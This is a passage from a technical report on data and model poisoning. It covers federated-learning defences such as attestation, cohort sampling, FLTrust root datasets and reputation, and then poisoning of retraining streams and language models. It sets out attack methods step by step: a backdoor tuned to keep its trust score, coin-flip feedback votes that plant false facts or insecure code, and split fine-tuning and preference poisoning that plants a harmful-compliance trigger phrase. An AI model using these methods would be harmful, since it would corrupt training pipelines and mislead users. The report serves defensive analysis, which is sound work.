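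Attesting a phone also doesn't limit its owner to one registration. The owner may be able to reset the phone or reinstall the app and register again with a new key. Phone makers avoid giving apps a permanent identifier because companies could use it to track people, so the operator can't easily tell when two registrations come from the same phone. Apple's service can help detect repeat registrations by giving the developer an estimate of how many keys a device has recently created for the app.

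Someone who extracts the certificate-signing key from one phone can create valid certificates for phones that don't exist. Manufacturers have often put the same signing key in a large batch of phones, so that a certificate doesn't reveal which phone it came from. Revoking a leaked key therefore also locks out every honest phone in the batch. Google publishes a list of revoked certificates, but the list only helps after someone notices the leak. Some newer phones obtain short-lived certificates over the network instead, which limits how long a stolen one is useful.

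The start-up check has a similar limit. If malware breaks into the operating system after the phone has started, the phone may still present a certificate listing the system as unmodified.

Attestation can raise the attacker's share slightly. Suppose 10% of the plant app's 95,000 honest phones fail attestation because they are too old or run a different operating system. If the attacker's 5,000 phones are all genuine, their share rises from 5% to 5.5%. The company may also lose photographs from regions where people keep their phones longer.

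### Contracts and audits among institutions

Identity is much easier to establish in a federation of hospitals. The members know one another, sign a contract and can visit each other's offices, so nobody can register 5,000 fake hospitals. The body that admits members acts as Douceur's central authority.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that this makes forged updates an unrealistic threat between institutions. An outside attacker would have to break into a professionally run organisation and stay there for much of the training. Alternatively, several members would have to collude and risk a breach of contract, or one would have to hack the others and risk criminal liability. Large data breaches are a poor comparison, they argue, because those attackers steal information quickly and don't alter the infrastructure.

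The argument is about how likely an attack is and doesn't limit the attacker's share. Several members can also be compromised at once. If six of ten hospitals use the same supplier to run their training software, someone who breaks into that supplier controls 60% of the federation, and no aggregation rule can defend against that without trusted data. Similarly, three clinics that belong to one company may count as three members even though one manager controls them all.

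A federation should therefore count independent owners and suppliers rather than signatures. Its contract can require members to report breaches, keep training logs and let an auditor compare a sample of training records with the original patient files. The audit can detect false data on a genuine machine, which attestation can't, but it covers only the records and period the auditor examined.

### From a share of the fleet to a share of the cohort

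The proofs limit the number of malicious clients in each round, whereas evidence about identity concerns the whole fleet. Suppose the plant company has shown that at most 5% of its phones are malicious, and sets its aggregation rule to tolerate ten in a cohort of 100. That looks like a wide margin, since the average cohort includes five. But with random sampling, the chance of more than ten is

1 − Σₖ₌₀¹⁰ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.1%

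where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k phones out of 100. With one round a day, this happens about four times a year on average, and the chance that it happens at least once in a year is about 98.5%.

One such round can do serious damage, because a trimmed mean that drops too few values lets an extreme one into the average. Clipping the updates first would limit the harm.

A larger cohort stays closer to the average. The next table keeps the tolerance at 10% of the cohort:

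| Cohort | Malicious phones tolerated | Chance of exceeding the limit in one round | Chance of exceeding it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.1% | 98.5% |
| 200 | 20 | About 0.1% | About 34% |
| 500 | 50 | About 2 in a million | About 0.06% |

The company could instead keep the cohort at 100 and raise the tolerance. Tolerating 16 malicious phones would reduce the annual risk to about 0.3%, but any larger tolerance reduces accuracy. A larger cohort avoids that loss but uses more phones. It also needs more computation, because Krum compares every pair of updates, so 500 phones would take about 25 times as much as 100.

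These figures assume that every registered phone is equally likely to take part, but only idle, charging phones qualify. If a fifth of honest phones qualify when a round begins and the attacker keeps all 5,000 of its phones plugged in, the attacker has 21% of the 24,000 available phones. More than ten malicious phones would then enter the cohort in over 99% of rounds. The company should therefore measure the attacker's possible share among available phones, and limit how often any one phone takes part.

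### How large a share is realistic?

Many attack papers assume that 20% to 50% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large fleets, because 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They therefore assume that at most 0.1% of clients poison their data and at most 0.01% forge updates.

The main argument that an attacker would control only a small share of devices is cost. An attacker who forges updates has to buy and modify phones, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one through a popular app. The attacker must then avoid malware scanners and keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or stolen passwords. A company insider might reach a much larger share, but would probably also control the server, which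 puts the attack outside the usual assumptions.

The 0.01% estimate excludes fake clients because Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already blocks Sybil attacks. They write that a provider whose attacker can run millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before it deploys federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri have protection against fake phones, but think that smaller applications built on other companies' code may not.

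Simple defences worked very well at these low shares in simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, which sampled 25 to 50 clients per round. With at most 0.1% of clients poisoning data or 0.01% forging updates, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point under clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. With 1%, the loss was still below one point in most settings. To test whether slow poisoning would build up, they also ran an attack with 0.1% of clients forging updates for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under clipping.

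Sampling explains much of this. With 1% malicious clients, a cohort of 50 includes none in about 60% of rounds, and more than five in about one round in 100,000. Sampling also explains why cohort size had no noticeable effect on attacks against the robust rules in their experiments.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that clipping is enough to protect production systems against untargeted poisoning. It also needs much less computation than the alternatives. For a cohort of 5,000, the server measures the lengths of 5,000 updates, whereas Multi-Krum compares about 12.5 million pairs of updates. Even with 10% malicious clients, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping on FEMNIST.

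Their results for plain averaging are less clear. The introduction reports that accuracy on FEMNIST fell by ten points when 0.01% of clients forged updates, but the main text reports a loss of about two points. The CIFAR10 simulation had 1,000 clients, so a single malicious client made up 0.1%, ten times the share they consider realistic.

Clipping also seems to work less well when attackers control a larger share of clients. In experiments by Mozaffari and colleagues with 10% of clients compromised, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell by 37 points with a clipping threshold of 0.5 and by 74 points with a threshold of 2. Without an attack, the threshold of 0.5 lowered accuracy by about five points. Late in training, honest updates became shorter than the threshold while malicious ones stayed at the maximum permitted length, so the attackers' influence grew. These results are consistent with the finding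 that clipping works at 1%, but they show how much it depends on keeping the share that low.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues covers the other end of the range, with 20 or 50 clients that all took part in every round. This resembles a federation of institutions more than a fleet of phones. They found that defences against forged updates generally did better when clients had similar data. When the data differed, only FLTrust, which relies on trusted data, kept average accuracy at around 80%. The next best defences averaged about 66%.

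Their averages also show why the case for clipping shouldn't be extended to targeted attacks, which Shejwalkar and colleagues left out of their experiments:

| Rule | Accuracy when clients forge updates, MNIST | The same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | The same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Clipping | 78% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Multi-Krum | 57% | 65% | 33% | 9% |

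Clipping improved accuracy when attackers forged updates, but barely reduced the success of targeted attacks. Multi-Krum reduced it much more, though an attacker who trains specifically to be selected by Multi-Krum can still plant a backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of malicious clients on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50. The largest drop in accuracy, about 35 points, came from clients that reversed the direction of their updates. When the malicious clients planted backdoors instead, the attacks' success rate rose by 4 to 37 points but accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who watched only accuracy wouldn't have noticed that the attacker's share had grown.

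For the plant app, even the most optimistic share could be too high. If 0.01% of the phones are malicious, the attacker has ten. Suppose each holds 20 photographs of hemlock labelled harmless, while one honest photograph in 10,000 shows hemlock. Over a year, the training rounds would use about 73 honest photographs of hemlock and about 73 malicious ones, so the attacker would supply about half of the hemlock data.

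## Trusted root datasets and client reputation

Robust aggregation needs an honest majority of clients, and evidence about their identities may not establish that one exists. Without one, the server needs its own reference to compare updates with. A root dataset is a small set of examples that the operator collects and trusts as that reference. Using one replaces the assumption of an honest majority with the assumptions that the examples are clean, resemble the clients' data, and stay current.

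### How FLTrust weighs an update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains a copy of the current model on the root dataset, as a client would. This gives the server's own update, g₀.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between g₀ and each client's update gᵢ. This is the client's trust score, except that negative values become 0.
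3. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In symbols,

g = Σ TSᵢ × (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) × gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ, where TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
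| B, honest | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| C, attacker | (−60, −80) | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) |

The plain average is (−18.67, −25.33), which moves the model far in the wrong direction. FLTrust ignores C and returns (2.18, 3.91). It also enlarges B's update fivefold, because Cao and colleagues expect short updates to come mostly from honest clients.

C can do better by sending (−3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.28. C then gets 14% of the weight, and the result is (1.47, 3.92). The first parameter rises by a third less than it would without C.

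The server's own update sets the reference direction and length for client updates but is not included in the average. When Cao and colleagues included it with a trust score of 1, an attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 7% to 94%. Removing the zero floor on trust scores raised the error rate to 28% even without an attack. Without rescaling, a client that enlarged its update could raise the error rate to 94%. Client updates are also needed, since a model trained only on the root dataset had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

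### Results with 100 trusted examples

In the main experiments, 20% of clients were malicious and the root dataset had 100 examples. The attacker knew every client's update and the server's rule. The table gives error rates in per cent. Its "worst attack" columns cover four untargeted attacks, including one designed for FLTrust.

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Trimmed mean, worst attack |
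|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clients' data differ | 4 | 5 | 6 | 23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 11 | 14 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 72 |
| Smartphone activity | 3 | 4 | 5 | 36 |
| Tissue images | 10 | 10 | 13 | 55 |

The trimmed mean did much worse although the server knew exactly how many clients were malicious. FLTrust doesn't need that number.

Under the attack designed against it, FLTrust stayed about as accurate as plain averaging with no attack, even when up to 60% of clients were malicious on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and up to 40% on the activity data. Under the older attacks, it tolerated up to 90% malicious clients on MNIST. Cao and colleagues also tested root datasets of 50 to 500 examples on MNIST and found that 100 were enough, with only slight gains beyond that.

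These root datasets were unusually good because the researchers drew them at random from the clients' own clean data and then removed those examples from the clients, which a real server can't do.

### Why a malicious majority can fail

If all honest updates point in the same direction as the server's, attackers can raise their trust scores only by sending updates in a less harmful direction. When 90% of clients are malicious, they can cut progress to 48% of the honest step, but no lower, by sending updates with a cosine similarity of 0.24 to the server's. These updates also push the model sideways.

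Honest updates usually contain a lot of noise, which makes this less reassuring. Suppose their cosine with the server's update is only 0.1. If 20% of clients are malicious and also score 0.1, they can put nearly all of their updates' length into one harmful direction. The aggregate then moves 0.1 times the length of the server's update in the server's direction and about 0.2 times that length in the harmful direction.

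Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the final model's distance from the best one and state that it holds for any number of malicious clients. The bound can't be informative in every case. Suppose the loss is an evenly curved bowl, the root dataset is perfect, and every client is malicious. If the clients all send the same update, almost at right angles to the server's, their tiny trust scores cancel out in the weighted average. Each round, the model takes a full step sideways and ends up slightly farther from the bottom.

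The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and that clients and server draw their data from the same distribution. Its lasting error is proportional to

σ₁ × √(2 / |D₀|) × √(d ln 6 + ln(3/δ))

where |D₀| is the size of the root dataset, d is the number of parameters, σ₁ measures how much the gradient varies between examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million parameters and 100 examples, this is about 189σ₁. Reducing it to σ₁ would take about 3.6 million examples. The experiments therefore support using 100 examples, but the theorem doesn't.

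### A root dataset that doesn't match the field

Cao and colleagues also drew a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. In a balanced ten-class set, each class makes up 10%. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Share from one class | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack designed for FLTrust | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
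| 10% | 11 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 40% | 12 | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| 60% | 15 | 90 | 21 | 68 |
| 80% | 16 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

At 60%, accuracy without attackers falls only slightly on either dataset, but the defence has already failed. An operator who checks a new root dataset only by training with honest clients could miss the failure.

The experiment varied only the mix of classes. A root dataset can also differ from field data in other ways, such as camera, lighting or season. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) simulates a provider that trains a model on sketches and then improves it with ten clients. The root dataset is 1,000 of the provider's training images. The first model was 97.66% accurate on the provider's evaluation set but 90.34% accurate on the clients' sketches. The gap is partly artificial, because the researchers gave clients the sketches that were hardest for the model. But field data often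 differ from the original data because they include cases that the first model handles badly.

This matters for FLTrust because the aggregate can never be longer than the server's update, g₀. Once a model fits the root dataset well, g₀ becomes short, and rescaling makes every client's update short too. The model may then learn little from field data, even if every client is honest. A model that retrains for years would have this problem if its root dataset never changed.

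An outdated root dataset also favours the wrong clients. Suppose the plant company collects its root photographs in June. In October, users photograph berries and bare stems, so honest updates mostly reflect those. An attacker who keeps training on June photographs can get a higher trust score than an honest user.

A hundred photographs are also too few for the plant app. They could cover at most 5% of its 2,000 species, and a random sample has only a 1% chance of including hemlock. The company could add 20 photographs of each of the 30 poisonous plants, 600 in all. The root dataset would then no longer reflect what users photograph, so the company would have to test whether the defence still worked.

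### Staying close to the anchor while planting a backdoor

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against clients that enlarge a backdoored update. This targeted attack succeeded at most 3% of the time, which is unsurprising because the server rescales every update. The backdoors that Lian and colleagues planted were more successful against FLTrust, although neither attack was adapted to the defence.

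The blue-coin attack could be adapted to trust scoring. Five malicious phones in a cohort of 100 each train honestly, then add a change to the coin's parameter alone, equal in length to their honest update. The combined update keeps 71% of an honest phone's trust score. If the server's update has length 1, the coin's parameter falls by about 0.025 per round, and the total for a photograph with a coin falls by 0.25. The hemlock warning, which had a margin of 0.8, disappears after four rounds. With clipping at a length of 1, it disappeared after two.

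The root dataset contains no blue coins, so the server's update is 0 for that parameter and can't reveal the change. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on FLTrust may exist.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A specialist hospital in a federation may send the update (−4, 3) when the server's update is (3, 4). The two vectors are perpendicular, so the hospital's trust score is 0 and its patient data does not affect the model.

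Adding some of those patients to the root dataset helps only a little. If a tenth of the server's update came from records like the specialist hospital's, the update would be (2.3, 3.9). The hospital's trust score would rise to 0.11, but client A's would still be 0.92. FLTrust gives more weight to clients that resemble the average case, so a hospital with rare patients gets little weight even when the root dataset includes them in the right proportion.

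Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, describe an alternative. The server pulls each update towards the root dataset's direction and keeps it in the average. For vectors of equal length, the adjusted update is

(1 − λ) gᵢ + λ g₀, where λ = c × (1 − cos(gᵢ, g₀))

and c is a setting between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, the specialist hospital's update becomes (−0.5, 3.5), so it keeps some influence. An attacker's (−3, −4) becomes (3, 4), the same as the server's update. The drawback is that the root dataset counts more as attackers multiply. If most clients sent the opposite of the server's update, the model would learn mainly from the root dataset.

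### Synthetic updates made by the server

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, accept that a root dataset can help against attacks like theirs but argue that it breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server holds no client data. The objection doesn't apply to examples that the operator produces itself. According to Cao and colleagues, Google had employees type with Gboard to create such examples.

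Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, add that a server can rarely know how clients' data are distributed. Their method, FoundationFL, uses no trusted data in practice. The server:

1. records the largest and smallest value that any client sent for each parameter, which gives two extreme vectors;
2. finds each update's distance to the nearer extreme vector;
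3. picks the update for which this distance is greatest and adds copies of it, by default one for every two clients;
4. applies the median or trimmed mean to the real updates and the copies together.

The copies make the updates more alike, which helps the trimmed mean and the median. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean had an error rate of 79% under an attack designed for it, and FoundationFL reduced this to 25%. On MNIST, FoundationFL's error rate was at most 12% with 45% malicious clients. With 50%, it rose as high as 64% with the trimmed mean and 27% with the median. FoundationFL therefore still needs an honest majority of clients.

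Its selection step can also choose an attacker's update. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a malicious one sends (0, 4). The extreme vectors are (3, 4) and (0, 1). The malicious update is 3 away from both, while (2, 2) is 2.24 away from both, so the server adds two copies of the malicious update. The median of the six updates is (0.5, 3.5), compared with (1.5, 2.5) without the copies and an honest average of (2, 2).

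Fang and colleagues assume that attackers can't see the synthetic updates, but also that attackers know the rule and every client's update, which is enough to compute the synthetic updates. Both attacks they describe as adaptive come from *A Little Is Enough* (2019), so neither was designed for this selection step.

The convergence proofs also cover a different algorithm, because they assume the server makes its synthetic updates from a clean dataset. An operator who cites those proofs would need the root dataset that FoundationFL was meant to avoid.

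### Trusted clients and past behaviour

The server can also use trusted clients as a reference. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows at least two honest clients. The server reduces all updates to the two directions in which they vary most, then groups nearby points, using the distance between the known honest clients to set how close points in a group must be. A second round of grouping is meant to recover honest outliers. This method could suit a federation whose operator runs some of the hospitals, but it could miss a poisoned update that barely differs from honest ones in those two directions.

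Reputation systems track each client's behaviour over time. FLDetector, for example, predicts a client's next update from its earlier ones. In the film model, an honest user who gives a 3 sends 0.2 × (3 − w), or 0.20 when w is 2. If w then rises to 2.2, the server predicts that the update will fall by 0.04 to 0.16, which is what the user sends. A fake client that always pushes towards −3 with λ = 10 sends −50 and then −52, but the server predicts −50.04 for the second update. The server adds up these prediction errors over several rounds and removes clients whose errors are consistently large. For a real model, it has to estimate from past rounds how fast gradients change.

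A dishonest user who always enters 0 sends −0.40 and then −0.44, exactly as predicted. Because the user is consistently wrong in every round, the history contains no warning. *KeTS* (2025) filters clients by trust score. For attacks that come from ordinary training but point the wrong way, it has an extension that also compares each update with a running average of past global updates and discards those that differ too much. That average is built from earlier rounds, so an attacker who has been shifting the model slowly has also shifted the average.

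A server can also weight clients by their record. It gives each update a score s between 0 and 1, for example the FLTrust score, and keeps a running reputation:

R ← 0.9 R + 0.1 s

Each client's reputation is used as its weight in the next round. A forgetting factor of 0.9 makes old rounds count less than recent ones.

None of this suits the plant app, because almost every phone in a cohort is taking part for the first time and has no record, whereas a hospital that takes part in every round soon builds one up.

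### Good behaviour as preparation

The main objection to reputation is that an attacker can earn it. The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' work decide in each round whether to poison or to gain trust by sending a genuine update.

A forgetting factor helps against a client that turns permanently malicious. Suppose a client scores 1 for 100 rounds and then 0 for ten. If its reputation is the average over its whole history, it is still 0.91, but with a forgetting factor of 0.9 it falls to about 0.35.

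The same factor does almost nothing against a client that attacks once every ten rounds. Even if the server catches every attack and scores it 0, nine good rounds restore the client's reputation to 0.94 before the next attack. The server could instead cut a caught client's reputation to 0 and let it rise by only 0.02 per good round. The attacker would start each attack with a reputation of 0.18, but an honest hospital flagged for one unusual round would take 50 rounds to recover.

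Reputation can also increase the attacker's share of the total weight. Suppose three of ten hospitals are malicious but have behaved perfectly, earning a reputation of 1 each. The seven honest hospitals each have a reputation of 0.5 because their patients differ from those in the root dataset. The attacker then has 46% of the weight, compared with 30% if all hospitals counted equally. Capping each hospital's weight at 0.6 would reduce this to 34%. A tight cap limits the weight an attacker can gain, but it also removes most of the benefit that reliable clients bring.

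All of these responses assume that the server can recognise a bad round. The blue-coin attackers' trust scores are still 71% of an honest phone's in the rounds when they attack, so their reputation barely suffers. Penalising a client also doesn't undo the damage, because a backdoor can remain in the model after the client that planted it has gone.

A client that can register again can escape a bad reputation. If newcomers get full weight, a penalty limits an attacker only until they re-register. If newcomers get almost no weight, the model learns slowly from honest new users. Reputation therefore depends on identity checks that make it hard to re-register. A contract does this for a hospital, but an app user may only need to reset their phone to get a new identity. An attacker can also break into a hospital that already has a good record and use its reputation.

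### Evidence about the anchor

A root dataset changes what an attacker has to compromise. An attacker who might otherwise need 5,000 phones may only need a contractor to relabel 20 photographs in a root dataset of 100. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset is poisoned, either because it came from the internet or because an insider altered it. The assurance argument therefore needs evidence about the people who handle the root dataset as well as the data itself.

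- **Who collected it.** The operator should be able to name who took and labelled each example, and show that none came from clients or a public website. The set is small enough for a second expert to check every label without seeing the first.
- **Who can change it.** One person should not be able to alter the examples alone. Signed versions and access records can show whether anyone did. The same applies to a list of trusted clients, where adding one name could be enough to mislead the server.
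- **How often the operator renews it.** A fixed date, such as the start of each season, sets a minimum. The operator should also renew it when known honest clients' trust scores fall, because that suggests the field has moved away from it.

Refreshing the root dataset also creates risks. If the plant company uses photographs that users have submitted, the attacker can supply some of the trusted data. The company should therefore collect the new photographs as carefully as the first ones. It should also rerun its simulated attacks before using them, because a biased set can look harmless when there is no attacker.

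The root dataset should be separate from the photographs in the release test. FLTrust steers the model towards the root dataset in every round, so a good result on the same photographs would show little about how the model performs on others. An insider who altered the shared photographs would also disable both FLTrust and the release test.

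## Poisoning through user feedback and retraining streams

An operator that retrains centrally on what users send can read every record, unlike a federated server, but it receives no client updates to trim, clip or compare. An attacker's influence depends on how many of its records the operator trains on and what the other records contain.

### Slow drift in a model that learns from its own traffic

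An anomaly detector for a website learns what normal requests look like and flags the rest. If it keeps learning from the requests it accepts, an attacker can gradually teach it to accept malicious ones. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can shift a very simple detector this way.

The detector represents each request as a point and keeps a centre, which is the average of past normal points. It accepts a new point x if x lies within a distance r of the centre c, and then moves the centre:

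c ← c + (1/n)(x − c)

The attacker has an exploit, a request that would break into the server, but it lies outside the detector's radius r, so sending it straight away would raise an alarm. The attacker instead sends harmless points as close to the exploit as the detector will accept, exactly r from the centre in the exploit's direction. Each one moves the centre by r/n, where n is roughly the number of points the detector retains. With n = 1,000, a thousand accepted points move the centre by a full radius.

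A detector that uses all its past data is harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the last. Here i attack points move the centre by at most r × ln(1 + i/n), so moving it three radii takes at least 19n points, compared with 3n for the detector with a limited memory. But a detector that uses all its past data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining it.

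These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. If a fraction ν comes from the attacker, the honest points pull the centre back. When the centre has moved by D radii, an attack point adds 1/n to D and an average honest point takes away D/n. The drift stops when the two balance:

ν = (1 − ν) D, so D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. With 20% the limit is 0.25, and with 50% it is a full radius. If the exploit lies farther outside the boundary than this, Kloft and Laskov conclude that the attack fails even with unlimited effort. (The journal version prints the condition with its inequality reversed.)

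In a 2010 preprint of the same work, Kloft and Laskov tested the bound on web requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 kinds of real exploit. The share of traffic an attacker would need ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, depending on the exploit. For the exploit that needed 15.2%, a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%, which makes the bound tighter than most bounds on poisoning.

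The proof assumes that honest requests keep the same average and that the detector accepts all of them. The second assumption weakens as the centre moves, because the detector starts to reject honest requests on the far side, which then no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator stop the updates and restore a safe version if the detector rejects more than a set share of honest requests. With a threshold of 0.5% and an attacker with 5% of the traffic, the limit on drift rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The operator needs enough data to estimate the rejection rate, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data, for example for 24 hours, before training on it.

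The limit holds because every honest request helps determine the detector's single centre. A larger model lacks this protection on rare inputs because an attacker with 5% of all records may supply every record on one subject, as with the hemlock photographs. For that subject ν is 1, so ν/(1 − ν) gives no limit.

### Attempts on live products

Spam filters learn from how users label mail as well as from the mail itself, so anyone with email accounts can try to poison them. Google has reported that spammers made at least four large attempts between late 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam".

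Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a less clear example. Users got it to post abuse after its launch on Twitter in March 2016, and the company withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. But users could also make Tay repeat their own words, so its abusive posts don't show how much it had learned from them.

Some products now train on live user behaviour, including Cursor's Composer, the coding model described earlier. Honest feedback can also move a released model in a direction its developer doesn't want, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

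### How votes change a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and samples one accordingly. Preference tuning shifts those probabilities towards the answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it, often with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

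Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Its loss for one vote is

1 − σ(fβ(R − z))

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and R is the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The term z measures how far the new model has moved from the old one on that prompt, β sets how strongly votes count, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as R rises, so training makes the answer more likely.

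Many people assumed that retraining on user feedback was fairly safe because honest votes should dilute dishonest ones, tuning seemed to change a model's style more than its knowledge, and users can rate only what the model has written.

### One account, a coin flip and a few hundred votes

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way round the last restriction. The attacker needs no access beyond that of an ordinary user, and in one test wanted the model to believe in a made-up animal called a wag:

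1. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model should reply that a wag is an animal in the African jungle. If tails, it should give a harmless answer, such as that Wag is a dog-walking app.
2. The attacker adds the question that other users might ask, "What is Wag?"
3. The model picks one of the two sentences and returns it as its own answer.
4. The attacker gives a thumbs-up to the false sentence or a thumbs-down to the harmless one, and repeats the process.
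5. The operator later tunes the model on everybody's votes.
6. Another user asks about wags without mentioning a coin, and the model is now more likely to give the false answer.

The coin is there so that the model gives the false sentence often enough for the attacker to reward it, but not every time, because a vote could hardly make the sentence more likely if the model were already certain to give it. The added question helps what the model learns carry over to ordinary conversations.

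Hilel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with simulated votes. They gave the tuned model two answers to each test question and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the false one.

| Target | Ordinary votes | Poisoned votes | False answer favoured, no poison | False answer favoured, with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up animal, coin flip only | 1,800 | 200 | 5% | 51% |
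| Made-up animal, coin flip and question | 1,800 | 200 | 5% | 65% |
| Fake financial news | 2,000 | 1,000 | 27% | 85% |
| Fake financial news | 10,000 | 1,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The fake news included a claim that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day. The insecure code switched off the check that a program is talking to the real server, which would let an attacker intercept the connection. An attacker who could write the model's answers directly into the training data reached 97% on the made-up animal. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed at about 60% throughout, so overall accuracy again did not reveal the poisoning.

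The evidence is weaker for code than for facts. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred votes are enough to shift the model towards insecure code, but their experiment used 2,000 poisoned votes in a set of 5,000. The scoring also matters, because a model can favour a false answer when a test offers only two answers and still rarely produce it unprompted in conversation.

*LLM Hypnosis* acknowledges that its experiments covered only one model and a handful of targets, and that commercial providers may already filter out poisoned votes. The ordinary votes also came from a dataset on which Zephyr had already trained, so they may have counteracted the poison less than fresh feedback would. The July 2025 preprint covers only KTO, but the abstract of the version accepted for ICLR 2026 reports that the effects also persist under DPO.

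### Flipped labels and poison spread over several stages

An attacker who can change ratings under DPO may simply flip them, so that the rejected answer counts as the preferred one. Simplified mathematics shows why this is easy to plan. Suppose a vector v describes how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one, and θ holds the changes that tuning has made to the model. The loss on an honest pair is

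ln(1 + e^(−βθ·v))

and its gradient is −βσ(−βθ·v) v. Flipping the pair changes the sign of v, which makes the gradient βσ(βθ·v) v. Since σ(a) + σ(−a) = 1, the difference between the two is exactly βv, whatever θ is.

The attacker can therefore choose the flips before training starts, without seeing the model as it changes. With β = 1 and pairs whose vectors are (2, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 2), flipping the first two adds (3, 0) to the gradient in every step that uses all the data. The defender can use the same sum to calculate that K flips change the total gradient by at most βKV, where V is the length of the longest vector. In a real language model the vectors change during training, so neither calculation is exact.

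Attackers can also divide their poison between training stages. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tuned models first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. They aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests that ended "I need an honest answer, no games." In the fine-tuning data they replaced some refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data they flipped the preferences in pairs that contained the phrase. The table gives results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

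| Refusals poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs flipped in DPO | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Honest preference tuning appeared to remove the backdoor completely, but the poisoned fine-tuning still made the later attack more effective. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", and it was stronger with PPO. Poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the reward model's data had almost no effect. Poisoning both worked on the larger models they tried, but not on the smallest.

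The compared strategies have the same total budget of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets. In fine-tuning, 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals is about 23 records, while the same percentage of the preference data may be a different number. The comparison therefore doesn't show which strategy needs the fewest records.

When a model retrains every week, each week acts as a training stage. Passing a test for poisoning after a week of unpoisoned data doesn't show that the earlier poison is gone. Unpoisoned stages can help, though. When Sanderson and colleagues put an unpoisoned DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, it suppressed the backdoor so well that the later poison could not revive it.

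### Counting records instead of shares

Most claims about poisoning limit the attacker's share of the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities questioned whether that is the right quantity to limit. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

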